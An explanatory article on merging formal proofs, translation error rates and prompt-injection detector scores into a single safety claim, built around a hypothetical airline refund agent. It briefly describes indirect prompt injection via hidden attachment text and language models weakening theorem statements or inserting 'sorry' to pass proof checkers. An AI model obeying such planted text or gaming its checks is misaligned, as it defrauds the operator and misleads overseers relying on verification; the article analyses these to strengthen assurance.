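# Combining formal proofs and statistical detector scores into one safety claim

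## The parts of a mixed safety claim

A mixed safety claim is a single statement that a system is safe, based partly on formal proofs and partly on measured error rates. Engineers make such claims because their systems combine parts that allow different kinds of evidence. A small rule engine can be simple enough for someone to prove that it follows its rules. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that such proofs are mostly out of reach for neural networks, because the networks usually lack a full specification to prove anything against and their failures are easy to find. Engineers therefore rely on testing and statistics for those parts.

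The assessors of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant faced this problem in the early 1990s, when they had to judge two protection systems together. One ran on about 100,000 lines of software, and they could claim only a low failure rate for it. The other was hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) started from this case in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* and asked how different kinds of evidence can support one claim about the whole system.

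### An airline refund agent

A hypothetical airline lets an AI agent decide refund requests. A customer writes in ordinary language, and a language model translates the message and its attachments into logical statements that the ticket is non-refundable, the airline cancelled the flight, and the customer wants the full fare. A policy engine checks those statements against the refund rules and approves or refuses the request. A proof shows that the engine applies the rules correctly. A detector scans the same text for hidden hostile instructions, and a human clerk reviews whatever it flags.

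The detector is needed because the proof does not protect against a false premise. If a fraudster hides text in an attachment that leads the language model to record a cancellation that never happened, the engine will approve the refund while correctly applying its rules. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes how attackers usually place such text in product reviews, calendar entries, table cells, or anything else that an outsider can write and an agent will later read.

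A formal proof is a machine-checked demonstration that, under stated assumptions, a model of a system meets its specification, which is a precise written statement of what the system must do. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built an engine that checks an agent's proposed actions against a set of rules. They wrote the enforceable parts of a benchmark's retail, airline and telecom policies as 45 rules in Lean 4, a programming language that also checks proofs. They then proved that whenever the engine returns "allow", the proposed action satisfies the logical meaning of the rules. Agents executed at least 33 forbidden actions without the engine and none with it. However, the proof doesn't cover the translation of the policies into rules. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them by hand, and the proof would not catch a mistake they missed.

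A detector gives each text a score, higher for more suspicious, and flags texts that score above a threshold picked by an operator. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method for setting the threshold, which is to score a collection of harmless prompts and place the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, say 5 percent, scores above it. At a given threshold, the miss rate is the share of unsafe cases the detector fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases it flags. A threshold together with its two error rates is called an operating point. AUROC, the figure developers most often advertise, doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random unsafe case above a random safe one, with ties counted as half.

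The airline's figures, all invented, are these:

| Part | Figure | Share of what | Count in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 10,000 requests a day, 1 percent hostile | all requests | 100 hostile, 9,900 ordinary |
| Translation | 0.6 percent false approvals | all requests | 60 |
| Detector, misses | 36 percent | hostile requests | 36 |
| Detector, false alarms | 5 percent | ordinary requests | 495 |
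| Detector, ranking | AUROC 0.95 | pairs of one hostile and one ordinary request | none |
| Proved engine | 1 in 1,000 doubt that the proof fits the deployed system | not a share of requests | none |

A false approval is a wrong or unsafe item that a check passes.

Real systems produce numbers close to these. Amazon sells a service that translates policies and chatbot answers into logic. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, introduces it with the example of an airline refund chatbot. In its strictest setting, the service wrongly approved 10 of 1,689 test items, or 0.6 percent. The nearest comparison for the detector is with tools that look for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to bypass its safeguards. At thresholds set for 5 percent false alarms, Tehabsim and colleagues found that one detector with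 an average AUROC of 0.950 missed 29.5 percent of attacks, and another with 0.943 missed 39.2 percent.

### Why the three numbers do not multiply

Someone selling this system might claim that it is 94 percent safe by multiplying one number for each of its three parts. The engine would count as 1 because it has a proof. The translation would count as 0.99 because its measured soundness is 99 percent, meaning that fewer than one request in a hundred wrongly receives a "valid" verdict. The detector would count as 0.95 because that is its score.

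The trouble is not that 0.94 is imprecise. It does not estimate anything. Multiplying probabilities makes sense when every factor is the chance of some event on the same random draw, with each later factor conditional on the earlier ones:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The 1 in the sales pitch means that a model of the engine satisfies a specification, which is either true or false and involves no random sampling. The 0.99 is based on whether a single randomly drawn request ended in a false approval. The 0.95 comes from comparing the scores of two randomly drawn requests, one hostile and one ordinary, so it is not the probability of any event on a single request.

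The product can stay the same while the system becomes much less safe. Raising the threshold until the detector flags nothing leaves its AUROC at 0.95 and the product at 0.94, but all 100 hostile requests now get past the detector each day instead of 36. If the threshold stays at its original setting and the hostile share of traffic climbs from 1 percent to 30, the product is again unchanged, while daily misses rise from 36 to 1,080. Read as a safety rate per request, 0.94 would mean about 600 unsafe outcomes a day. That is far more than the 60 mistranslations and 36 misses in the airline's normal traffic, but far fewer than the total under attack, so the product cannot serve even as a cautious bound.

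The calculation would still be wrong with 0.64, the share of hostile requests that the detector catches, in place of the AUROC. The result, 0.63, would at best describe a day when every request was hostile.

Huang (2026) writes in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* that a guarantee enforced by a gate, a count on a test suite and a monitor's detection rate "are not interchangeable" as evidence about AI agents. Huang sorts claims by what they can support. An exact claim holds on every run of a system, under stated assumptions. A suite claim reports what happened on a named set of tests. A risk claim bounds the probability of a violation in use, and a suite result alone does not establish one. Amazon's 10 errors in 1,689 are a suite result, which the airline can treat as a risk figure only after someone has argued that the test questions resemble its own traffic.

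### Chance in the world and doubt about the world

In a mixed safety claim, "probability" can refer to whether a request will fail or to whether the proof is about the right thing. The first is what Littlewood and Rushby call "uncertainty in the world", or aleatory uncertainty, and the second is "uncertainty about the world", or epistemic uncertainty. In their example, someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss. Someone who does not know whether it is fair has a further uncertainty, which many tosses will reduce. According to *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026), more data improve the estimate of the odds, but the variability remains.

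The airline's 0.6 percent is a random error rate, which produces about 60 false approvals a day, perhaps 50 on one day and 70 on another. The 1 in 1,000 is the probability that the proof does not fit the deployed system. Whether it fits is the same for every request, so this figure does not mean ten bad requests a day. If the airline changed a rule last month and the specification still has the old version, the engine can go wrong whenever that rule matters, until somebody notices. If the specification is right and the other assumptions hold, the engine never wrongly approves anything.

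Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give a formula that shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability that a piece of software is free of dangerous faults, and *q* the chance that it fails on one occasion if it is faulty. Then

P(no failure in *n* occasions) = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.999, the result never drops below 0.999, however large *n* grows. A component that fails independently on one request in a thousand has the same "1 in 1,000" figure, but its chance of getting through a day of 10,000 requests without a failure is about 1 in 22,000.

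The line between the two kinds is not perfectly sharp. Littlewood and Rushby treat the chance that a component is imperfect as chance in the world, by imagining the program as a random pick from all the programs the same development process might have produced. They keep "doubt" for the assessor's uncertainty about the size of that chance, and for the possibility that the documented safety properties are the wrong ones. An airline with one engine mainly needs to know which work would reduce each figure. A better translator lowers the 0.6 percent. The doubt about the proof shrinks when someone compares the specification with the current rules, or confirms that no refund can bypass the engine. Measured rates are also uncertain, since a finite test only estimates them.

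### What an end-to-end claim must name

Safety engineers combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard, under which a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on safety cases for the most capable AI models, uses nearly the same words. The claim "94 percent safe" doesn't specify an application, an environment, or what would count as unsafe.

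The harm should be defined before any arithmetic. For the airline, the natural choice is a refund paid in violation of the written policy. This leaves out wrongful refusals and damage done through words alone. The second omission is significant. Sankar and colleagues found that attacks whose harm lay in the agent's reply, which an engine that checks actions does not inspect, still succeeded in 30.2 percent of customer-service and travel episodes with the engine running, against 41.0 percent without it. A loosely chosen success measure can also miss the harm entirely. In 30 of the telecom runs that Huang examined, an agent violated the policy by restoring a phone line after reading that its contract had ended, and the benchmark scored 22 of those runs as successes. The airline must also decide how to count hostile requests that get past the detector, because they do not always end in a payout.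 Counting every miss as a harm is the cautious option.

A mixed safety claim also needs a unit. Rushby and colleagues note that engineers state safety requirements per occasion of use, as a rate, or over total exposure, such as the whole life of an aircraft type. The airline's false approval rate of 0.6 percent of requests can also be stated as 60 false approvals a day, about 22,000 a year, or up to 3 percent of sessions affected when a customer makes five requests per session. When one alarm stops a whole task, the choice of unit can change the verdict on a product. One detector in Liu's tests flagged 30.1 percent of harmless tool outputs, which are the data an agent fetches as it works. Tasks in that test involved three or four such outputs on average, so the detector would have stopped 69.1 percent of harmless tasks.

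The conditions of use are the longest part of the claim to state and the most harmful to omit. Liu measured a detector that caught 72.2 percent of injected instructions on one agent benchmark and 15.2 percent on another, both at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. False-alarm rates can also change with the setting. When Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's threshold for 5 percent false alarms on curated prompts, it produced between 11.6 and 27.2 percent on prompts from real users, depending on the language model. The claim should also state the share of traffic that is hostile. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), the fraction of a detector's flags that were correct fell from 0.893 to 0.070 as attacks went from one input in ten to one in a thousand. At the airline, roughly one flag in nine is a real attack. All these detection rates come from attackers who were not trying to evade the particular detector,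 and an attacker who did try would succeed more often.

The claim's conditions include the version of the system. Huang replayed the 30 forbidden restorations through a gate designed to block them, and the gate rejected all 30. The prohibition therefore holds exactly for the gated system, provided every such call goes through the gate. The system that produced the recordings violated the prohibition 30 times.

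What remains is the confidence. Bensalem and colleagues write a statistical guarantee in the form

P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

where the error is the failure probability on the inputs that the system meets in operation, ε is the bound on it, and 1 − δ is the confidence that the bound holds. Confidence depends on how many independent trials stand behind a figure, which is often fewer than it seems. One rule in Huang's telecom data went unbroken in all 456 runs. Treated as 456 independent trials, that puts the violation rate below 0.66 percent with 95 percent confidence. But the runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and with tasks as the unit the bound is about 2.6 percent.

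A usable claim for the airline would be something like "with 95 percent confidence, no more than *x* percent of refund requests end in a payment that the written policy forbids." The claim would apply to traffic of the tested kind with at most 1 percent hostile requests, with the detector at its present threshold and every refund passing through the proved engine. It must also account for the 1 in 1,000 doubt about the proof. Adding that doubt to *x* makes it look like a steady ten bad refunds a day. Subtracting it from the confidence lowers 95 percent to 94.9, which is closer to what the doubt means but doesn't show how bad the outcome would be if the proof did not fit.

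## What a formal proof contributes and what it assumes

The 1 in 1,000 doubt about the airline's engine has to cover everything that can go wrong even when the proof is valid. A proof covers every input that its statement allows, whereas a test shows only what happened on the inputs somebody tried. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) puts the practical limit of random testing at a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000. Aviation authorities want the most dangerous failures to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Rushby cites an estimate that confirming such a rate by testing could take 114,000 years.

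A proof checker confirms a theorem, which usually has this shape:

for every input *x*: if A(*x*), then S(*x*, M(*x*))

Here M is a model of the program, A collects the assumptions about its inputs and surroundings, and S is the specification. For the airline, M is the engine as the proof language represents it, A includes the assumption that the statements about the ticket are true, and S requires that the rules allow every refund the engine approves. The checker rejects the derivation if any step doesn't follow. It has no access to the airline's policy manual, the server where the engine runs, or the customer's real ticket. So refunds can go wrong even with a valid proof if S differs from the policy or requires almost nothing, if M differs from the running program, if A is false for some request, or if the tools have a fault.

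### What Anthropic and Theorem proved

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that the language model Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), describes this as work that used to take experts years.

The team started from fuzz tests, which feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to some of the library's functions. The team took 239 entry points from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzz testing open-source software, and turned each test's expected outcome into a theorem about all inputs of a permitted size. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the Rocq proof assistant checked them.

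EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The program is a single-threaded static binary (one file containing all the library code it needs). It is compiled for RISC-V processors and runs on a model of Linux with a fixed memory limit.

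Within those terms, the theorem gives a far stronger guarantee than a clean testing record, because there are about 10²⁴⁰ different inputs of exactly 100 bytes and fuzz testing could try only a tiny fraction of them. It guarantees nothing beyond those terms. A program that unpacked a file into the wrong contents without crashing could satisfy the theorem. The theorem also does not cover a function that no entry point calls, a 70 MB file, or an application that uses the library from several threads at once. Where Claude patched bugs in a library, the proof applies to the patched version. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that it could not prove.

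Compilers produce different machine code for x86 and RISC-V processors, so a proof about one build carries over to the other only if someone can show that the two builds behave alike. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, points out that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but much more common in real deployments.

An airline that used one of these libraries to read attachments could enforce some of the assumptions, for example by rejecting files of 64 MB or more before they reached the library. It could not enforce the assumption that real Linux behaves like the model.

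### Specifications that are wrong or nearly empty

Suppose an airline's policy refunds a non-refundable ticket only when the airline cancels the flight, but the specification allows a refund whenever anyone cancels the booking. A refund engine proved to meet that specification would also give refunds to passengers who cancel their own trips.

A specification can also be too strict. Two rules in LeanGuard, Sankar and colleagues' engine, were stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and 164 calls failed only because of them. In separate tests, agents without permission to change any record completed 12.5 percent of harmless tasks, down from 53.1 percent. The theorem still held, but it covers forbidden actions, which an agent rarely takes when it can do almost nothing.

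Some specifications are true only because the situation they cover never occurs, which logicians call vacuity. For example, "Every refund above €5,000 has a manager's approval" holds in any system that never handles such a refund. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the idea to work by Beer and colleagues in 2001 and describes vacuity checks as a standard step in commercial model checkers, tools that search a model for violations of a specification.

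Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any claim can be proved from them. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45. Researchers gave an automatic formalizer the false claim that 3ˣ⁺² = 51, and the tool wrote a theorem in which *x* had to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem's assumptions contradicted each other and the false claim became provable.

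Engineers can catch many such cases mechanically. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. A statement about Fresnel integrals prompted this check. Its translation back into ordinary language had looked faithful, and only a review of the proof exposed the contradiction. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether language models can fix real software issues with proofs, attaches a probe to every specification that must fail to verify. If the probe passes, the specification may accept any program.

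In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often accepted proofs have little to do with the intended specification. They used Dafny, a language in which programmers can attach an "ensures" clause to a piece of code to state what must be true of its result. Dafny's verifier tries to prove the clause. Without one, it still checks things like whether the program terminates, but not whether the result is right.

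The team reproduced an earlier pipeline by Li and colleagues, in which a language model writes Dafny code to be converted into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7, ten times per problem, on three sets of coding exercises. For every program that the verifier accepted, they checked whether at least one `ensures` clause referred to something defined in the separate specification file.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
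|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Share of accepted programs with any ensures clause | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Share of accepted programs with a clause tied to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

A developer could truthfully report that 99.1 percent of the HumanEval programs "verified" when fewer than one in fifty had a proof tied to the specification. The other programs may still be correct, as the pipeline's programs passed HumanEval's basic tests 92.6 percent of the time. Vempaty and colleagues also stress that a proof can have content without referring to the specification. Their check rejects a useful clause written directly into the code, but accepts a predicate that is always true if it has the right name. The example in Li and colleagues' prompt has no ensures clause, which may largely explain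 why so few proofs were tied to the specification.

Their second experiment is more worrying for anyone who relies on proofs. The team's own pipeline rejects any component whose proof lacks the reference. On two sets of Rust exercises, it produced 1,080 and 1,545 fully verified programs, of which 11.5 and 14.8 percent, respectively, failed hidden tests. This can happen when the specification is too weak. If a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires a result of at least zero, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 still passes verification. Faults in the conversion to Rust or in the tests themselves could also explain some failures, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

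Good code can also have a weak proof. In the second set, 1,316 programs were fully verified and passed the hidden tests. Only 535 of them also passed further checks, which included running the specification on right and wrong answers to see whether it distinguished them.

### The model and the running program

Many proofs are about a model of the code that a person or a language model wrote after reading it. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark in which Claude had to model the part of the Etcd database that keeps its servers in agreement. Etcd uses a published algorithm called Raft, and Claude returned essentially the specification from the Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Specifications from leading language models scored close to 100 percent on syntax but only about 46 percent on agreement with the code. A proof checker would still accept valid proofs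 about the parts of a specification that don't match the code.

The surest way to extend a proof about a model to the code is to prove that the two behave the same way. In Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, engineers first proved a property of a model of a blockchain's balance checks, then later proved that the C++ function behaves the same way as the model. An easier option is to run the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results, which catches some differences but can't rule out others.

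Others prove theorems about the machine code instead of the source code, so that a compiler bug cannot make the running program differ from the one in the proof. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, did this for the reference library of the Signal messaging protocol. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor behaves. Software has checked the proof, so people need to read only the 26,000 lines. That is about three times the length of seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines of C and one of the best-known verified programs. In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026) finished a proof that seL4 keeps applications from learning each other's secrets on a common type of processor, and published the result with a link to the proof's list of assumptions.

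Even a proof about machine code depends on the hardware. A "verified chip" works as intended only if it was made and installed correctly and receives the right data and power. According to *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021), the most anyone can truthfully say of such a chip is that verification has made certain design errors far less likely.

### Inputs that the proof takes on trust

LeanGuard is a good model for the airline because Sankar and colleagues state their guarantee alongside its conditions. The theorem guarantees that, for every action the engine allows, some rule permits the action, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and no part of the evaluation ended in an error. The engine judges each action from the proposed call, the session history, and evidence that a software adapter reads from the live database. So if the evidence matches the real state of the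 database and every consequential call passes through the engine, the agent cannot make a change that the formal policy denies.

The team did not count text that an agent reads in a tool's output as evidence, so a planted note claiming that the customer has already agreed has no effect. But some actions require a record of the customer's consent. In the experiments, a separate language-model call stood in for a confirmation screen, and its mistakes could produce consent that no customer had given. When the team audited 88 sessions that a language-model judge had flagged even with the engine in place, many of the complaints came from the judge's errors. Others came from incorrectly generated confirmations and from requirements that the formal policy did not include, neither of which contradicts the theorem.

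The hypothetical airline's engine is more exposed because it relies on the customer's message and attachments to establish that a flight was cancelled. If an adapter looked up the flight in the airline's records instead, hidden text could no longer change that input. The airline would then depend on the accuracy of its flight records, which is probably much safer.

A proof's assumptions can fail without any attacker. Rushby gives the example of a proof that treats a square root as exact when the computer rounds it. Attackers also look for assumptions, and Rushby notes that people who test secure systems by trying to break in regard them as the most attractive targets.

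### The checker and the tools around it

The checker is probably the safest part, although people new to the subject tend to worry about it most. Many proof tools keep the code that decides whether a proof is valid very small. HOL Light's core, for example, is about 400 lines long and has been proved sound using a stronger version of the same tool. Checking also makes it possible to use proofs written by language models without trusting the models. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that if a model invents a bad proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

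A checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem states what was intended. A model that has to pass the checker can weaken the statement until it is easy to prove. Chaudhuri and colleagues guard against this by accepting a proof only if it establishes the specification they have already approved. A model can also skip the proof. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Dafny has annotations that switch off a proof obligation. LeanGuard's build therefore includes a script that rejects any theorem that depends on "sorry" or on a nonstandard axiom.

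A verified program also depends on software other than the proof checker. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes fuzz-tested a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a buffer overflow, a common memory error, in the Lean runtime. Lean programs need this supporting code to run, but the proof did not cover it.

### Rushby's hazards and the probability of imperfection

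In 2009, Rushby listed three hazards to formal verification. First, people may misunderstand the requirements or assumptions. Second, they may formalize them badly, so that the formal statements contradict each other, are consistent but wrong, or leave gaps, for instance between the most detailed design analysed and the code that runs. Third, the proof tool may be unsound and accept a false theorem.

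He then ranked them, leaving out contradictions because engineers can rule them out by constructing an example that satisfies all the statements at once. He put wrong formalization first, gaps second and unsound tools a distant third. He based this ranking on personal experience, but the recent evidence fits it. *Verified but Vacuous* and the Etcd model both provide examples of wrong formalization, and the zlib bug was in a gap.

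Rushby proposed expressing the remaining doubt as a probability of imperfection, the chance that a component believed free of critical faults contains at least one. He wanted a probability because system-level safety targets are probabilities, and because under certain conditions an assessor can multiply this one by the failure rate of another component that does the same job. For a system whose other component fails once in 10,000 demands, he suggested aiming for a probability of imperfection of about 1 in 10,000. He would allot most of that to wrong formalization and gaps, and 1 in 100,000 to the tools.

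He thought a careful assessor could get to roughly 1 in 10,000 for each of the first two and 1 in 100,000 or less for the third. Together these come to about 2 in 10,000, which is the right order of magnitude but twice the budget. More importantly, nobody measured these figures. Rushby writes that other people found flaws in some of his specifications, but that none invalidated a theorem. This is encouraging, but it is one expert's record.

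As a rough comparison, between one in nine and one in seven of the fully verified programs in the Rust experiments failed a hidden test. Language models wrote those specifications, and Rushby had in mind small, simple components that experts examine at length, so nobody should apply that rate to a well-reviewed engine. Still, an airline that claims 1 in 1,000 is claiming a result about a hundred times better, and it should be able to point to the work that made the difference. Rushby recommends "challenging" a specification by trying to prove statements that should follow from it and checking that statements that should not follow have counterexamples. The airline could start by challenging its specification with the case of a passenger who cancels their own trip.

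Rushby considers wrong requirements the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, yet he leaves them out of his calculation. He argues that a verified backup component takes its requirements straight from the safety case, so an error there would undermine the whole system and not just the software. That is reasonable for a reactor's shutdown logic, but much less so for a refund engine, whose rules come from a policy document that the airline revises for commercial reasons. The airline's figure should include the chance that its rules are out of date.

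### Why it is not a failure rate

An engine without faults never fails, so Rushby's formula for a single request needs only one term:

P(failure) = P(failure if imperfect) × P(imperfect) ≤ P(imperfect)

The inequality comes from assuming the worst case, that an imperfect engine fails every time. For someone who doesn't know whether the engine has a fault, 1 in 1,000 is therefore a cautious upper limit on the chance that a randomly chosen request goes wrong.

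That limit is still not a daily error rate. If the only possible fault is an outdated rule that affects 2 percent of requests, the airline makes either no wrong decisions a day or about 200, even though the average over both possibilities is 0.2 a day.

The 11.5 percent in the Rust figures is a share of programs, each with its own design, not the rate at which any one program gives a wrong answer. Some may fail on nearly every input and others on one in a million.

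This is also why the airline can't measure the figure by counting requests, although it can for the translator. One day without a wrong refund would almost rule out the 2 percent fault, if someone checks the refunds. But a fault that one request in a million triggers has a 99 percent chance of not appearing in a day of 10,000 requests, so a day without a wrong refund is almost no evidence against it. Someone comparing the specification with the policy might find it in an afternoon.

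A probability of imperfection applies to one version of a design, and every rule change produces a new version. If the airline updates its rules weekly and each update independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a fault, the chance of at least one faulty version in a year is about 5 percent. The wrong refunds would be concentrated in the weeks when a faulty version was running.

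## What 99 percent soundness means for translation into logic

The airline's figure of 0.6 percent false approvals for its translator matches the results An and colleagues published for Amazon's translation service, Automated Reasoning checks (ARc). They summarize those results as more than 99 percent "soundness". Logicians call a method sound if it never proves anything false from true premises. A method either has this property or lacks it, so a soundness of 99 percent must measure something else.

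### From a policy document to a verdict

In the first of ARc's two stages, a language model splits the policy document into passages and turns each one into variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for logic solvers. The software merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and gathers the rules into a single policy model. People can then optionally correct the policy model.

The second stage runs each time a chatbot answers a question. Three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises (the facts of the case) and a conclusion (what the answer claims). A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once, then compares the translations. Each translation's confidence score is the share of the three that imply the same claim. In the strictest setting, ARc continues only if all three do. The solver then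 checks the claim against the policy model.

An and colleagues illustrate this with a park that charges $50, or 75 percent of that in the low season. Seniors get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10 percent. The park also sells credits worth $1 for 60 cents each, but visitors who use them get a smaller discount of 25 percent. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot answers no. This is correct if the senior uses no credits, because the price is then $35.75, but with 15 credits the senior gets in for $35.34. The solver found this case and showed that whether the answer is true depends on whether the visitor uses credits. Two Claude models that judged the answer without a solver both classified it as valid, after dismissing the credits without working out the price.

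ARc can return seven verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or its translation exceeds a size limit |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few of the translations agree |
| No translation | The policy model has no vocabulary for the text |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy model |
| Invalid | The policy model and premises rule out the conclusion |
| Valid | The policy model and premises guarantee the conclusion |
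| Satisfiable | The policy model and premises allow the conclusion but do not guarantee it |

Only "valid" counts as an approval. An operator can send any other answer back for rewriting or pass it to a person.

### What the solver guarantees

The condition for a "valid" verdict is

M ∧ P ⊨ C

where M is the policy model, P the premises and C the conclusion. In words, C is true in every situation where M and P are both true. Logical soundness belongs to this step alone. Unless the solver has a bug, it never reports that the condition holds when it does not, and no percentage is involved.

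The condition can hold even when M, P or C is wrong. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, identifies translation as the main bottleneck in systems of this kind. In one of its examples, a language model added permissions and return obligations that were not in the source text. If M includes an invented rule, a solver can correctly derive an answer that the real policy does not support.

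Measured soundness covers the whole pipeline, including these mistakes. An and colleagues define it as one minus the share of all decisions that are false approvals. They score verdicts, not translations, so 99 percent soundness does not mean that 99 percent of translations are right. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues point out in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) that incorrect formulas can still produce the right verdict. For example, if a translator misses one reason to refuse a refund, the verdict is still right when the refund is refused for another reason.

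Scoring the formulas directly is difficult because a sentence can have several good translations. Brunello and colleagues give the example "Every student passed some exam". A translator can treat passing as a relation between a student and an exam, as a single property of the student, or as getting a sufficient grade. The best choice depends on what the other sentences are about.

### Rebuilding the 99.4 percent

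An and colleagues started with 391 labelled question-and-answer pairs about 59 policy documents. They kept 377 as valid answers and 14 as questions that the documents could not answer. They then made 172 faulty answers by removing conditions, reversing claims or merging contradictory conditions. ARc judged each of the 563 items three times, using policy models that nobody had corrected. In the strictest setting, the 1,689 decisions came out as follows, with "unsupported" covering every answer that is not valid:

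| | Approved | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Unsupported answers | 10 | 548 | 558 |
| Total | 179 | 1,510 | 1,689 |

Four different rates come from this one table:

- Measured soundness: 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4 percent
- Precision, the share of approvals that are right: 169/179 = 94.4 percent
- Recall, the share of valid answers that ARc approves: 169/1,131 = 14.9 percent
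- Share of unsupported answers that ARc approves: 10/558 = 1.8 percent

A buyer who hears "99 percent sound" will probably assume that fewer than one "valid" verdict in a hundred is wrong. In this test, 5.6 percent were wrong, and roughly six out of seven valid answers were not approved. The true rates could differ noticeably, since the test produced only ten errors. An and colleagues call the 1.8 percent figure a false-positive rate because "positive" here means approved. For a detector, a false positive is a false alarm about something safe, so the 1.8 percent corresponds to a detector's miss rate.

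A checker that approves nothing has a measured soundness of 100 percent because it makes no false approvals. A program that ignored the text and approved 1.8 percent of items at random would score about 99.4 percent, the same as ARc, even though a third of its approvals would be wrong. A program that approves everything scores 99 percent if 99 percent of the answers are valid. In the abstract of their paper's first version, from November 2025, Bayless and colleagues presented soundness above 99 percent as a sign of a near-zero false-positive rate, but this inference depends on how many unsupported answers the test contains.

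An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, so they also report recall. In their comparison, LINC, an earlier system that also combines a language model with a theorem prover, had a higher measured soundness than ARc, at 99.9 percent. But LINC approved only 6.6 percent of valid answers and failed to produce a usable translation in 696 of the 1,689 decisions.

An and colleagues chose soundness over precision because their customers wanted to know how likely any one request is to end in a false approval. That rate is useful to an operator whose chatbot handles thousands of conversations a day, since multiplying it by the traffic gives the expected number of bad approvals. But An and colleagues also argue that, at 99.4 percent soundness, "valid" verdicts are reliable enough to reduce human review. Precision measures that reliability, so a clerk deciding whether to skip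 a second look at an approved refund should use the precision figure, 94.4 percent.

### When the mix of answers changes

A third of the test items were unsupported. If *u* is the share of unsupported answers in some other stream of traffic, and ARc's two error rates stay the same, then

measured soundness = 1 − 0.018*u*

wrong share of approvals = 0.018*u* / (0.018*u* + 0.149(1 − *u*))

| Valid answers in the traffic | Measured soundness | Approvals that are wrong |
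|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.8% | 1.3% |
| 67% (the test) | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 99.1% | 10.7% |
| 10% | 98.4% | 51.9% |
| 0% | 98.2% | 100% |

As the share of valid answers falls to zero, approvals go from almost always right to always wrong, but measured soundness barely changes. An operator could still advertise 98.2 percent soundness when none of the answers are valid.

If the airline's translator behaves like ARc, it will make 60 false approvals a day only if about two-thirds of its 10,000 requests are valid. If none were valid, it would wrongly approve about 180, or 1.8 percent. The airline would do better to record that 1.8 percent rate and multiply it by its own share of unsupported requests.

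The 1.8 percent may also change. An and colleagues warn that their mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes language models make. A missing condition is probably harder to notice than a yes changed to a no, so traffic with more missing conditions could have a higher rate.

### Correcting the policy model by hand

An and colleagues also tested ARc on Ryanair's refund policy, before and after people corrected the policy model. The 62 test cases came from the policy's sentences, a language model and three people.

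| | Unsupported answers approved | Valid answers approved | Measured soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected model | 2 of 18 | 11 of 44 | 96.8% |
| Corrected model | 0 of 18 | 20 of 44 | 100% |

Without corrections, the service missed its own 99 percent target on Ryanair's policy, and two of its 13 approvals were wrong. The corrections took several hours, and many concerned exceptions. The policy first states that passengers who do not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and only later lists exceptions. The language model had turned both passages into strict rules, so when a test answer correctly stated that a passenger denied boarding could get a refund, ARc returned "impossible" and listed the two conflicting rules.

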